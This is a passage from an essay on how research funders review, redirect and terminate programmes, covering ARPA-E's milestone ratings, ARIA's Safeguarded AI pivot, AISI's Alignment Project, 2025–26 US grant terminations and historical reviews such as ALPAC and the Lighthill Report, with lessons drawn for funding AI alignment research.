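The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) went further in that direction. Large agencies must appoint an evaluation officer, publish an evaluation plan each year, and write a "learning agenda", a list of the questions they want to answer and how they intend to answer them. This avoids reducing everything to one grade, as PART did. But agencies don't have to say what they will do about the answers, so an agency could complete and publish every study on its list without changing any budget.

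### The grant terminations of 2025 and 2026

The federal government later ended many research grants, but for reasons that had little to do with results. In January 2025 an executive order told agencies to end programmes linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Agencies then terminated more than a thousand grants worth nearly $2 billion at the University of California alone. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026), the administration argued that the government doesn't have to keep funding research that no longer fits its priorities.

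Researchers at the university sued, and in July 2026 the agencies admitted in court filings that they had used keywords to find grants to cut. *White House Used Keyword Screening to Kill Billions in California Research Grants* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that the researchers' lawyers said the agencies used "general criteria" instead of assessing each grant's compliance or performance. The National Science Foundation (NSF) took its keywords from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz. The list included ordinary words such as "historically" and "institutional", according to the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026).

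Some instructions came from outside the agencies. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes messages from Zachary Terrell, who worked at NSF for the Department of Government Efficiency, a short-lived cost-cutting office. In May 2025 Terrell wrote that the White House had just sent a list of misinformation-related grants for NSF to end. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later told Congress that the White House wasn't involved in which proposals NSF funds. The White House denied any contradiction and said Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office.

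Courts have mostly objected to the terminations, though not in every respect:

- In June 2025 a federal judge called the National Institutes of Health's termination directives "arbitrary and capricious", as Waldman (2025), in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*, reported. That August the Supreme Court let the agency go ahead with the terminations during the appeal.
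- In May 2026 an appeals court found that the DEI-related cuts in California probably violated the First Amendment. But Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that it removed protection from grants that agencies had ended by form letter.
- In July 2026 a judge in Massachusetts ruled that the government can't cancel existing grants because its priorities have changed, according to Gillies (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*.
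- In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in the California case, which continues.

NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026, accusing the university of failing to disclose foreign funding, according to Newsday. The accusation concerns the university's conduct, not what the researchers found.

An elected government can reasonably want different research from its predecessor, and the courts are deciding how far it may cancel existing grants to get it. However the courts rule, these terminations weren't updates on evidence, because the agencies would have ended the same grants even if the research had been going very well. Anyone who later uses lists of discontinued grants to study which lines of research failed will have to exclude them. Ending the grants early also meant losing evidence. When the Department of Transportation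 cancelled three grants led by one professor at the University of California, Davis, 77 researchers abandoned 79 unfinished projects, and nobody now knows what most of those projects would have found.

Private foundations also change their priorities, with far less scrutiny. A foundation that drops an agenda because its priorities changed should say so in writing. Otherwise, other funders may assume that it saw a bad result.

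### What a private funder could adopt

OMB's performance criteria would fit on one page of a grant agreement. Here is what the invented lie-detector team might write, with made-up numbers:

| Criterion | The team's commitment |
|---|---|
| Intended outcome | AI companies run the detector before they release a model |
| Minimally effective | It catches 70% of lies of a kind it wasn't trained on, wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and beats simply reading the model's written reasoning |
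| Successful | It catches 95% with the same rate of false alarms, and at least one company agrees to hold back models it flags |
| First annual milestone | Results on three kinds of lie that another team has chosen |
| Termination point | At 18 months, the work ends if the detector still can't beat the simpler method after the team has rechecked its labels and tried other layers |
| External review | A panel that includes a researcher from a rival agenda and someone from a company that might use the detector |

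OMB's timetable of one review every three to five years would be too slow for alignment. Between two reviews, a funder on that timetable could have missed both the early enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's turn away from them. An annual review would be better, with an extra one whenever somebody publishes a serious negative result about the method under review.

The allowance for basic research would suit theoretical work, where researchers can't always commit to a numerical target. A team working on corrigibility could instead commit to producing a definition precise enough for a critic to look for counterexamples. There should still be a set date for someone to decide whether the work continues.

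The "results not demonstrated" grade is also worth copying. It distinguishes an agenda that nobody has tested properly from one that has failed a good test. These call for different decisions, because the first still needs a test and perhaps more money to run it. But the grade should expire, say after a year, or a team could keep it indefinitely by avoiding any test its agenda might fail.

GAO made two suggestions that a foundation could follow more easily than a government. One was to review similar programmes in the same year so that decision-makers could compare them. A funder could assess all its work on detecting deception together, and might find that the cheapest method is doing best. The other was to keep a central record of whether anyone had acted on past recommendations. OMB had no such record, but a foundation with thirty grants could keep one in a spreadsheet.

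PART's single score and annual efficiency measure aren't worth copying. PART also didn't specify how each grade would affect funding, which a funder would need to do. A funder could set a default, such as not renewing an agenda that misses its own "minimally effective" threshold, and require anyone who overrides it to explain why in writing. A fixed formula would be a mistake, since Gilmour and Lewis point out that a programme may perform badly because its budget is too small.

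## Project milestones and early termination

PART graded whole programmes, but a programme can contain dozens of projects, and someone has to decide which to stop. In most public research funding, staff award a grant and then rarely intervene. ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, reviews every project each quarter and can change it or end it early. It has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009 (Hiar, 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*). The agency also let outside researchers analyse its internal records, so there are figures on what happened to projects that missed their targets.

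### How ARPA-E manages a project

ARPA-E copied much of its design from DARPA, the defence research agency. Its programme directors are scientists and engineers on three-year terms. They design programmes, recommend projects to fund and manage those projects, and they don't have to follow reviewers' scores. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of an assessment published in 2017, found that about half the funded projects would not have been chosen if ARPA-E had simply funded the top-scoring proposals. When two proposals had the same average score, directors were more likely to pick the one that reviewers disagreed about.

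After a project is selected, the team and the director negotiate a budget, a timetable and technical milestones. The average award was $2.3 million, and projects were planned to last from six months to four years. Each quarter the team reports its data, and the director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. A go/no-go milestone is one important enough that missing it puts the project's funding in question.

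When a team misses a milestone, ARPA-E staff first talk with the team to try to find out what it has learned. If the target was too ambitious, they may lower it, postpone it or drop it. If a team meets its milestones easily, they may make later ones harder. Directors can also recommend changing a project's budget or length, or ending it. On average, ARPA-E added $0.2 million and half a year to each project.

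### What happened to projects rated red

Directors rated 55% of project-quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. Ratings tended to persist from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red rating was serious, but projects could recover from it. If a project's next rating depended only on its current one, a project rated red would have about a 26% chance of being red a year later and a 28% chance of being green. Some improved ratings may overstate a project's progress, because a director could raise the rating by changing the milestone the project had missed.

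ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. The true rate may be higher, because the same chapter elsewhere lists only 234 completed projects by the end of 2015, out of 471 started, so the 440 may include some that were still running. With 234 as the total, the rate would be 11%. On either count, serious trouble was much more common than early termination, since 39% of projects had at least one red quarter and ARPA-E ended somewhere between one in eight and one in four of those. A project that missed a go/no-go milestone therefore usually continued.

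All but three of the terminated projects were rated red at the end. We would expect this if ARPA-E ends projects because of their results, but the director who rates a project also recommends whether to continue it. A director who had already decided to end a project would have a strong reason to rate it red. Ratings from someone with no say in the decision would be better evidence.

ARPA-E has no rule that ends a project after a set number of red quarters in a row, and some projects recovered from several in a row and ran to full term. The National Academies defended this discretion with the example of a lead researcher who falls ill, since a rigid rule might end the project for a reason unrelated to the science. A default rule that directors could override in writing would handle that case just as well, and the overrides would provide a record of how often directors made exceptions.

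Short terms might also make projects easier to stop, because new directors didn't choose the projects they inherit. About 70% of projects changed director at least once. The assessment found no link between a change of director and early termination, but with only 25 terminations to study, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also found no sign that projects suffered when a director left.

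### Learning or moving the goalposts

At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had changes at least once a year on average. The real figures are probably higher, because the database recorded only additions and deletions, and staff sometimes typed a new target over the old one instead.

A team may change a milestone because it has learned something, or to avoid admitting failure. Suppose a lie-detector team promised to catch 70% of new kinds of lie by month nine, but caught 45%. The director then deletes that milestone and sets a new one of 50% by month twelve. The original target may have been unrealistic, but the team may now pass without having solved anything.

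Suppose instead that the team finds that a third of its training examples were mislabeled. The director replaces the milestone with a test on corrected data in month twelve and keeps the 70% target. This change follows from the team's discovery, and the project can still fail. The two cases would look the same in ARPA-E's database.

The National Academies couldn't tell from ARPA-E's records whether changes to milestones affected a project's ratings. To find out, they said, ARPA-E would have to record systematically why it changed each milestone. It would also need a comparison group, which is extremely difficult to create in a government programme.

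A funder of alignment research could start by logging changes to a project's milestones. Each entry would record the old and new milestones, the date, the result that prompted the change, the person who proposed it and the result that would now end the project. If a team revises its milestones four times and each revision makes it harder for the project to fail, the funder should be suspicious even if every reason sounds good. The funder could also keep rating the project against its original plan. A project that is on track under the new plan and failing under the original may still deserve support, but someone should have to make the case for it.

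Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, studied how ARPA-E staff changed projects' budgets and timelines. Staff made changes often, especially to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. They were reacting to results, as updating requires, but a funder with the same habit might fix or cut its weakest projects while missing chances to expand its best ones.

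Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. This suggests that staff were good at spotting weak projects, but the cuts may also have disrupted the teams, and nobody knows what the teams would have produced without them. Goldstein and Kearney had consulted on the 2017 assessment and used the same agency's data, so their study doesn't independently confirm it.

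### Tolerating early failure

The economist Gustavo Manso argued in 2011 that the right incentives depend on the kind of research. According to the National Academies' summary, he thought strict termination rules and short-term rewards can work well for "exploitation", or improving a known technology. "Exploration", the search for something new, involves many early failures, so it needs tolerance for them and a long time horizon. A researcher who expects to lose a grant after one bad result will probably propose something safer.

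How far this conflicts with ending projects early depends on how often good projects miss their early milestones. Imagine a funder with 100 projects that cost £1 million each, ten of which would eventually succeed. Halfway through, with half the money unspent, 80% of the projects that would eventually fail miss a milestone. The funder ends every project that misses:

| Share of good projects that miss | Projects ended | Successes left | Total cost | Cost per success |
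|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 9 | £63.5 million | £7.1 million |
| 40% | 76 | 6 | £62 million | £10.3 million |

If the funder had let all 100 projects finish, each success would have cost £10 million. Strict termination is a good deal when few good projects miss the milestone. If 40% of good projects miss it, the funder loses four of its ten successes and pays slightly more for each of the remaining six.

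The calculation treats all successes as equally valuable, which is unrealistic for high-risk research. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) points out that one success can justify many failures, and that nobody can measure the frequency of one-in-a-thousand ideas quickly enough to help politicians decide whether to keep a programme. If the most important project is among those that miss an early milestone, even the rule in the top row could be a mistake.

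After Tony Tether became director of DARPA in 2001, the agency made more use of go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. In the same period, the share of its funding that went to academic researchers fell by half. The milestones may not have caused this, since Tether was also moving the agency towards applied research.

A funder can tolerate failure without continuing every project. It can end a line of work and pay the same people to try another, so they keep their jobs. It can also write milestones that a team can meet with a negative result. If the milestone is to build a lie-detection probe that catches 70% of new lies by month nine, a team that does excellent work on a bad idea will miss it. If the milestone is to test by month nine whether the probe can catch 70% of new lies chosen by another group, the team can meet it whatever the result. The funder can still end the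 work if the probe fails, but the team has less reason to hide the result.

### The 2026 review of ARPA-E

The National Academies published a second review of ARPA-E in August 2026. According to the accompanying news release, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), the review urged Congress to keep funding the agency reliably. Companies that won awards later had more patents and follow-on funding than applicants that didn't. However, ARPA-E had chosen the companies it thought most promising, so its funding may not explain all of the difference.

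The committee could have reached the opposite conclusion, since its terms, according to the National Academies, allowed it to recommend either continuing or terminating ARPA-E. Termination was a real possibility because President Trump has repeatedly tried to eliminate the agency or cut its funding.

The review committee also asked ARPA-E to communicate its broader impact better, including lessons from projects that missed their milestones. The agency kept detailed internal records but apparently wasn't telling outsiders enough about its failures. The committee also recommended performance measures that reward risk-taking. These recommendations support each other, because staff who get credit only for successes have little reason to write up a failure.

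### ARIA changes its plan for Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also gives programme directors a lot of freedom. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple designed and initially led. The early 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through "gatekeepers" that check such guarantees.

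The plan had three technical areas: building mathematical tools (TA1), developing AI systems that could use them (TA2), and trying them on real problems (TA3). For TA2, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) then offered a single £18 million grant for the whole TA2 agenda, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

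ARIA cancelled the competition because it now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the capabilities it had planned to pay for, and that a dedicated team would therefore be much less valuable. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that measurements by METR, the evaluation nonprofit, showed the same thing.

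Dalrymple hadn't realised that ARIA could stop the competition so close to the deadline. When Dalrymple told two colleagues that they would probably choose no winner, one of them, the chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive then agreed. Before every large award, a funder could ask whether it would still launch the same competition today.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of TA3 grants for physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. It said that AI progress had falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Existing TA3 projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few teams that had made "exceptional progress" might get extensions. ARIA's notice didn't define exceptional progress, so outsiders can't check whether it applied a consistent standard.

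Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over from Dalrymple and published a revised plan in May 2026. She confirmed in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million would go to TA1 instead. Another reason for changing the programme's aims, she wrote, was that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA would concentrate on making society more resilient.

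Cancelling the TA2 grant looks like a real update. ARIA would probably have awarded the money, nearly a third of the programme's budget, if AI had progressed as slowly as it expected. It stopped before signing a contract, so it didn't have to break one, although applicants lost the time they had spent on their bids. The evidence of an update would be stronger if the announcement had said how much progress Dalrymple originally expected.

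ARIA based the change on evidence about AI progress and politics, none of which tested whether its mathematical tools work. It said that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged", and it increased the tools' funding. In Lakatos's terms, ARIA revised the protective belt and kept the hard core. That may well be right, but ARIA didn't say in its announcement what result would make it cut the tools too.

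The next stage might produce such a result. A funding call open until July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to do adversarial evaluation. If attackers can break systems that the programme's teams have verified, the proof could be faulty, or it could be correct but leave out something important about the real system. ARIA would learn more about its central idea from either flaw than from another jump in model capabilities. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so ARIA would have little time to act on what it learned.

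### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a coalition of governments, companies and charities that funds alignment research. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project's first round attracted more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants. The coalition's total funding reached £27 million.

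AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked applicants to describe their deliverables and timeline in at most 500 words. Reviewers also looked for clear objectives, expected outcomes and plans for dealing with risks. Shortlisted applicants then worked with an AISI researcher to improve their proposals, including their theory of change. That researcher doesn't sit on the final assessment panel. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this is to avoid advocacy bias.

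The guidance doesn't ask applicants to predict their findings. A team could include a prediction under "Expected outcomes", but it could also promise a paper and some code without saying what it expects to find or what finding would make it change direction. AISI could fix this by adding one question to the form.

The funder has much more control after it awards a grant. The *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard contract for projects funded by the UK's science department (DSIT), provides for monthly reviews against agreed performance measures, while ARPA-E's reviews are quarterly. After a review, DSIT can continue the grant, raise or cut it, redefine the measures, require the team to fix problems, or end the project. It can also treat progress it considers unsatisfactory as a breach of the agreement.

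These powers may matter less than they seem to. AISI recommended that projects it funds directly last only four to six months. The contract also allows termination without a breach, but it requires 30 working days' notice, which is six weeks, or about a quarter to a third of such a project. With grants this short, the more important decision is whether to fund the same work again. Early termination would save more on the coalition's longer projects, for which AISI recommended a limit of two years, but other funders may use different contracts.

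The contract has the same problem as ARPA-E's milestones. If DSIT redefines a measure after a disappointing month, people can later tell whether the team had learned something only if the reason was written down.

Some of the other rules could discourage exploration. AISI tells applicants that if a team can't complete its project, the funder may end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless there are "valid reasons". At the end of the project, AISI also checks whether the team achieved all the agreed outcomes. A team that shows its own method doesn't work should pass both checks. AISI could say so, since researchers who aren't sure they would pass may choose a safer project.

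Project teams can request more money by submitting a rationale, a budget and an impact assessment, but AISI doesn't guarantee it. AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect applications to reopen for a new round in summer 2026, but by August its *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason for the change, so other funders can't tell whether the first projects had disappointed it.

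### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is a much larger funder. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Its methods are harder to assess from outside, and it isn't clear what it asks alignment grantees to predict.

A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that the foundation renews past grants "with a special focus on ambitiously scaling-up the best performers". ARPA-E had nearly the opposite emphasis, as its staff responded most to poor performance. Scaling up the best performers makes sense if a few projects produce most of the value, but a funder also needs a policy for the other grantees and a way to identify the best ones that doesn't depend on how much they publish.

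The same post says that the foundation has too few people to investigate grants, and that hiring one fewer grant investigator usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The shortage could also affect renewals, because a busy grantmaker may find it quicker to renew a familiar team's grant than to check whether last year's expectations came true.

In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects from a current funding call than it had planned. The fund wasn't an alignment agenda, and Coefficient Giving didn't explain the decision in its short notice.

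The funding of Timaeus, an alignment research group, shows how hard it is to judge success by later funding. Manifund lets selected people give away donors' money. Its article *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start Timaeus. The group later merged with Resolution and received $160 million, which Manifund calls Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Manifund argues that a few successes like this can prove the value of its programme.

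One breakthrough can make up for many failures, but the later grant shows only that Timaeus and Resolution convinced another funder, not that they made AI safer. If each funder treats the previous one's support as a sign of success, an agenda can keep growing without anyone testing it.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a post written for donors, suggests a better measure, which is whether a named outside organisation or person will take a costly, publicly documented action by the end of 2028 that relies on a project's new work. Transluce would meet it only if a leading AI company or a government institute documented that it had used Transluce's tools in an official model evaluation. Citations and attention on social media don't count. As the post acknowledges, the measure doesn't suit every project. Community resources, for example, can help many researchers without any single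 organisation taking a costly action that relies on them.

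## Research programmes ended or redirected after outside review

A funder can ask outsiders to judge a whole programme, and governments have sometimes appointed committees to do this. Four well-documented reviews changed programmes that were ten to twenty-five years old: machine translation in the United States, artificial intelligence in Britain, an American search for cancer viruses and an American study of children's health.

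### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated some carefully chosen Russian sentences into readable English. For about a decade afterwards, the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on machine translation. They wanted to turn foreign technical writing into English that read as if an American scientist had written it. In 1964, at the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

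ALPAC reasoned in *Language and Machines* (1966) that an agency could fund such research either because it was good science or because it would soon meet a practical need. Most of the money had gone to machine translation for the practical reason, so the committee judged it mainly on that basis.

The committee first checked whether there was a shortage of translations. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month. The committee then compared human translation with the Air Force's machine translation system, whose output people had to correct. The corrected translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, and an average document took 109 days. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words and returned 50 pages in 15 days. The prices aren't quite comparable,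 because an English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, but the human service was still much cheaper.

A 1965 study had also tested how well people understood the Air Force's translations. ALPAC reported how much worse readers did than with a human translation:

| Text | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% | 21% | 29% |
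| Physics, corrected by a person | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, corrected by a person | 5% | 11% | 23% |

Raw machine translations were cheap to produce but slow to read. Hutchins (1996) reports in his history, *ALPAC*, that the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper overall for any document with more than 20 readers.

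ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended funding linguistics as a science, along with practical aids for human translators. In a small German experiment, translators took on average 66% longer with ordinary reference books than with a computer-generated glossary for the text.

Hutchins thinks ALPAC was right that the translations were poor but finds several faults in its case. The committee pointed out that the 1954 sentences were more readable than recent output. But the 1954 system could handle only a few prepared sentences, while the four newer systems had to translate an article they hadn't been set up for, and two of them were still prototypes. When 22 translators corrected machine output for the committee, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet in the main text the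 committee quoted at length from one who disliked the work. Its figure of $20 million for ten years of research also included spending on other things, and Hutchins puts the true figure nearer $12–13 million.

Some users were happier than ALPAC's account suggests. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had regularly used uncorrected machine translations over the previous two years. The translations cost no less than human ones but arrived much sooner. R. Ross Macdonald, director of the Georgetown project, told Nelson that "freely usable" machine translation was four or five years away, or perhaps less. His forecast was wrong, and nine years after the ALPAC report, Locke (1975) wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers still couldn't predict meaning.

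### Lighthill's survey of British AI

By 1971 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, and Edinburgh wanted an American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on fluids, for an outsider's view, and Lighthill spent two months on the review. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he charged for 39 days' work, which came to £491.40.

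In 1973 the council published Lighthill's survey with several replies, now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed text, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two, and included programs that played games or moved coloured blocks around a table. Lighthill thought A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, but B had neither good results nor a good reason to exist. Without B, he saw no single field of AI to fund.

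Lighthill's main technical criticism was that researchers had underestimated the "combinatorial explosion". A program that can choose among ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further ahead. Lighthill argued that programs escaped this problem only when people built in a great deal of knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Many researchers had promised general-purpose methods, but these had done badly.

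He also compared AI with a cheaper alternative, conventional control engineering, which had already produced an automatic aircraft landing system that outperformed human pilots. By contrast, he thought computer recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted.

An overview published with the report on a British computing history site describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and the council. Research continued, but no one attempted another major programme until 1982.

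### How AI researchers answered Lighthill

The replies to Lighthill's report were less hostile than its reputation suggests. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, wrote that his only disagreement was that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software.

Donald Michie, who led a large part of Edinburgh's work, was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified, too hasty and unwilling to consult enough AI experts, especially abroad. Lighthill had, however, drawn on the work or comments of several leading Americans, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his picture of the field from Michie himself, because Michie had given the council a very similar one in the mid-1960s, with automation at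 one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark.

McCarthy, a founder of AI research in America, made the most important objection. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1974), he wrote that if the three categories were taken seriously, most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately", because the categories left no room for studying problem-solving independently of its applications or any resemblance to the brain. McCarthy thought this study should be the field's main scientific activity. If he was right, Lighthill had judged the central part of AI by how much it helped two neighbouring fields.

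Lighthill's response to one success supports this criticism. Terry Winograd had just written SHRDLU, a program that could discuss and move blocks in response to ordinary English. Lighthill praised this category B program highly in a postscript, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer" and expected the best further work to come from category C. He may have been right not to generalise from one program, but he also protected his theory from the best evidence against it, much as Lakatos said researchers do.

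### The Zinder committee and the search for cancer viruses

The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) started its virus programme in 1964, hoping to find viruses that cause human cancers and make vaccines against them. Wade (1971), in *Special Virus Cancer Program*, called it a uniquely ambitious attempt to aim basic research at a specific goal. The programme's managers planned the work and paid for it mainly through contracts rather than grants for projects that scientists proposed.

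After growing criticism from other scientists, the institute's advisory board appointed a committee of nine under Norton Zinder, a geneticist. The committee interviewed contractors, staff and the groups that reviewed contracts. *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, a March 1974 article in the newsletter The Cancer Letter, summarises the committee's findings. In the 1972 budget year, the programme gave out $42 million in 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000 each. The average virus research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the institute's parent agency, was about $60,000.

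Most members of the groups that reviewed contracts held generous contracts themselves. Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Renewal was almost automatic, and the Zinder committee thought this partly explained the poor quality of some of the research. The programme's targets had become vague while its budget grew. It seemed to have become "an end in itself, its existence justifying its further existence", which describes reaffirmation well.

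The committee nonetheless supported the science. It thought viruses probably caused some human cancers and that total spending was appropriate. It recommended ending every existing contract over three years and letting the contractors compete with everyone else for new money. Outsiders would hold most seats on the review groups, and anyone who overruled those groups would have to give a reason. The committee also wanted to keep the programme's supply of standard viruses, cells and animals, but open it to any qualified scientist.

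The board accepted the recommendations and appointed some of its members to check that the institute carried them out. One was Frederick Seitz, who had formed ALPAC ten years earlier. When they reported that it was too soon to say much, the board's chairman asked them to keep watching for at least another year, according to the Cancer History Project.

*Anticancer Vaccine Trials Due in Three-Four Years; Virus Research Opportunities Described*, a later article in The Cancer Letter, said the programme had entered a "new era", partly because of Zinder. The headline's forecast was too hopeful about the viruses the programme was studying. The first vaccine found to prevent a human cancer came from research on hepatitis B, which can cause liver cancer. Tumour viruses still proved scientifically important. In 1976 researchers showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal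 chicken cell, which helped show how cancers arise without a virus. Work on the same family of viruses later helped scientists identify HIV.

By 1974, the programme had not produced a vaccine or shown that a virus of the kind it mainly studied caused cancer in people. A strict test of its original promise might have ended all of its work. The committee instead removed the protection that had let weak projects continue and left the good ones to win new funding.

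### The National Children's Study

In 2000 the US Congress authorised a study to follow about 100,000 children from before birth to age 21. Researchers hoped to learn how chemicals, air pollution and living conditions affect health. By the time NIH closed the study in December 2014, it had spent more than $1.2 billion and enrolled only a few thousand children, all in a pilot.

The main National Children's Study was supposed to start recruiting in 2009 and finish in about five years. The plan was to find women by visiting households, but this was slower and more expensive than expected at the first seven pilot sites, according to the National Academies' *The National Children's Study 2014* (2014). The study's managers tried other ways of recruiting in 2011 and revised the design in early 2013. That March, Congress asked for an outside review and barred NIH from signing contracts for the main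 study until 60 days after the review was complete.

The panel reviewing the National Children's Study reported in June 2014. It thought the study could still be extremely valuable, but recommended changes to its design and oversight, including regular, independent outside review (Medical Xpress, 2014). The NIH director, Francis Collins, then asked a second group whether the study was feasible as planned, given growing pressure on NIH's budget. COSSA's *NIH Discontinues the National Children's Study* reports that on December 12 the group said it was not, and recommended that NIH pursue the same goals with new and more affordable designs. NIH closed the study, stopped collecting data and dissolved the office that ran it, as Bouscaren (2014) reported in *After 14 years, NIH Cancels National Children's Study*.

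The two groups were answering different questions, so their conclusions didn't flatly contradict each other. The June panel had to judge whether the design would produce sound results that applied to the whole country, and the December group whether NIH could carry it out on a tight budget. A study can be worth doing and still cost too much, so whoever writes a review's question has a lot of influence over its conclusion.

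In 2016 NIH started a programme called ECHO, which combines data from many existing studies of children. ECHO kept much of the earlier programme's goal but used a different method. Because researchers had recruited the children for different purposes, the combined sample can't represent American children as well as a single national sample could have.

### How independent the reviewers were

None of the four reviews came from people simply defending their own grants, but some of the reviewers faced other pressures. The agencies that had paid for machine translation also paid for ALPAC. According to Hutchins, two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. Their experience helped them judge the work, but they had already made up their minds about it. Macdonald complained that the committee hadn't talked to anyone on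 the Georgetown project, though it did hear from several other active researchers.

Lighthill had no stake in AI, but the council gave him what the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls "quite a strong steer" about what it expected him to find. He had also long believed that the best research stays close to practical problems, and Agar traces Lighthill's criticism of category B to this belief. A reviewer who believed this would probably have marked down work on toy blocks even if it had been going well. A funder choosing a reviewer could ask about such beliefs as well as financial interests.

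The Lighthill and ALPAC reports were also not fully independent verdicts on language research, because Lighthill cited ALPAC as evidence that machine translation had failed.

Outside reviewers noticed a weakness in the normal oversight of both the virus programme and the children's study. Contractors had reviewed contracts in the virus programme. The National Academies recorded that the steering committee for the children's study pilot consisted of the study's own staff and the contractors collecting the data. Advisers like these know the work well, but they are unlikely to recommend stopping it.

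### Whether they judged programmes by their own promises

The ALPAC report judged machine translation against what researchers had promised, which was fully automatic translation. When the Georgetown project tried to produce something useful after eight years, it had to have people correct the output, and ALPAC counted this as failure. Victor Yngve, who ran the machine translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed that uncorrected output served no useful purpose. He still expected machine translation to work, but only once machines could "understand" what they were translating.

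Lighthill also compared AI's progress with what its researchers had promised. Scientists had written to him in 1972 predicting human-scale general intelligence in the 1980s and machines smarter than people by 2000, and he thought it wise to ask how earlier predictions had turned out. But he acknowledged that the boldest predictions came from a minority. Holding the whole field to them is a little unfair to the careful researchers.

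The Zinder committee had less to judge the virus programme against, because the programme's targets had become so vague. It mainly examined how the programme chose and renewed its projects. The children's study had hardly any scientific results to judge, but its pilots showed that it would miss its schedule and exceed its budget. This was probably the easiest of the four failures to recognise, yet acting on it fully took about four years from the end of the first pilots.

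### Whether the funder had already decided

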